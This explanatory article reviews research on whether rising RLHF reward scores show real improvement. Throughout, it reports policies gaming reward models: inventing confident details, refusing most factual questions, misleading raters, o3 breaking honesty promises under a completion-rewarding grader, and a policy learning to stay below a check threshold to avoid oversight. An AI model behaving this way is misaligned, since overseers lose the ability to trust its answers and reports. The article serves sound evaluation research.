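Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, though reward no longer rose while correctness fell. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two setups. In programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

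The reply makes the study weak evidence about how often standard RLHF misleads people. It still shows that people can come to approve of more wrong answers when the reward can't check correctness, a situation that can also arise when raters lack time or expertise. The reward rose in both the original study and the rerun, but correctness stayed flat in one and rose 23 points in the other, so a rising reward alone doesn't show whether a model has become more correct.

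### Confident tone and internal signals

If a model sounds more confident after training, the most likely explanation is that confident answers scored higher, as expected when raters prefer assertive answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty before reinforcement learning began, and the policies trained on it then invented more details.

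Failure to answer is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge. After the Llama policy was trained against the Llama reward model, the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35 percent to 2 percent, but it left 98 percent unanswered. The policy probably still had the knowledge but stopped answering because explaining how to look up the answers earned a higher score.

Some training methods also produce an internal estimate that people could mistake for confidence. PPO's value network predicts the reward that the policy will receive, so a high output means the answer is likely to score well with the reward model. These predictions inherit the reward model's errors and prompt offsets.

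Wen and colleagues looked for a signal of correctness inside the trained programming model using a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it detected those programs almost perfectly. On the model trained by reinforcement learning, the probe did little better than random guessing. A better probe might succeed, but judging correctness from a model's activations is evidently not straightforward.

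A rising reward also doesn't show which goal a model is pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

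A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The documents described an automatic code grader for verifiable rewards, not a reward model trained on preferences, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. Their argument about identical behavior also applies to preference scores, but the percentages don't.

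A policy can exploit a reward model without any aim of doing so. Wang and colleagues searched for answers that scored well with the training reward model but not with the gold models, and found no text addressed to the grader. The answers differed mostly in their use of lists, formatting, summaries, disclaimers and links to resources.

### Checks that would support a claim of improvement

Fresh human comparisons are the most direct way to check whether people prefer the new model. Raters compare answers from the old and new models to the same new prompts, without knowing which is which. The results can also test how well the score predicts preferences. If every new answer scores 1 point higher than the old one, raters should choose the new answers 73 percent of the time. The Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy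 improved significantly, but not by the amount the reward model predicted. Much of the mismatch arose because the policy's answers had moved away from the reward model's training data.

Human comparisons measure which answers people prefer, so a claim that a model has become more accurate needs other evidence. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced and had a financial incentive to be right, but they still accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained.

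A held-out reward model costs less than human evaluation and can score every saved version of the policy. It should not be used in training or in deciding when to stop, and it should preferably be built from a different base model and trained on different raters' judgments. If its score levels off while the training reward model's score keeps rising, the later gains may not reflect better answers.

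If the scores from the training reward model and the held-out reward model both rise, the two models may share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that comparing reward models' scores with each other cannot rule this out. Suppose ten reward models all score Everest answer B 0.8 points above answer A. B could be better by that amount and the models accurate, or A could be better and the models could all overrate B equally. Only outside evidence, such as a thermometer reading, can decide between these cases. The paper also cites an audit of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in which agreement between scores and labels across all prompts greatly overstated how well the scores picked the best of four answers to one prompt. A held-out reward model therefore needs to be tested on how well it compares answers to the same prompt before anyone relies on it.

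Correctness tests provide evidence about accuracy from outside the reward score. They should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. In Wang and colleagues' results for the Qwen policy trained against the Llama reward model, invented details fell from 83 to 17 percent and correct answers fell from 41 to 21 percent, so the policy looks far more honest or far less capable depending on which figure is reported. That study also included questions that have no answer, which test whether a model admits what it can't know.

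These tests become less informative if training starts to reward passing them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues checked an answer against the gold score during training whenever the training reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. Answers that failed lost reward. The policy then produced slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that it was learning to avoid being checked.
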